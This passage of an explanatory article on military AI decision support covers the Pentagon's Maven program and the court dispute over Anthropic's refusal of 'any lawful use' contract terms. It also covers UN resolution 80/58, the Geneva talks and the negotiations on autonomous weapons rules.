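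Someone senior would have to impose this division. In a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's use of AI, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In a separate review of AI purchases, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from each purchase, and all four agreed. One lesson from Maven should be to find out what users think the supplier has promised.

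### What the Anthropic dispute settled

Hegseth's strategy also required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused these terms for Claude because they could allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that attack without human intervention. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in September, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. In October, 17 former officials urged the appeals court to rehear the case.

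The September ruling favours the government's power to penalise a supplier that insists on its own limits, but it leaves open how much human judgement an attack requires. Claude was already advising people through Maven on what to strike, and the dispute was not about that use. A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the required amount of judgement to the law, which does not specify how long an officer must look at the evidence.

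### What governments have agreed

No treaty specifically covers military decision support, although the law of armed conflict applies to attacks that rely on it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it, and Iran abstained. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but objected that this one could lead to global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

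The resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that governments and other participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They broadly agreed that more talks would be useful but reached no other consensus.

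States have gone further on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly has called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The ICRC would keep AI decision-support systems out of nuclear command.

States are negotiating separately over autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to work towards rules by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but left open whether the rules will be binding. Even a strict treaty on those weapons might not cover an officer who approves a software-generated list of targets without reading the evidence, because a human has formally made the decision.

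At the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control of military AI. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States considers the UN the wrong place to debate superintelligence in the military. Supporters of international rules plan to meet again at a summit on responsible military AI in Nairobi in April 2027.
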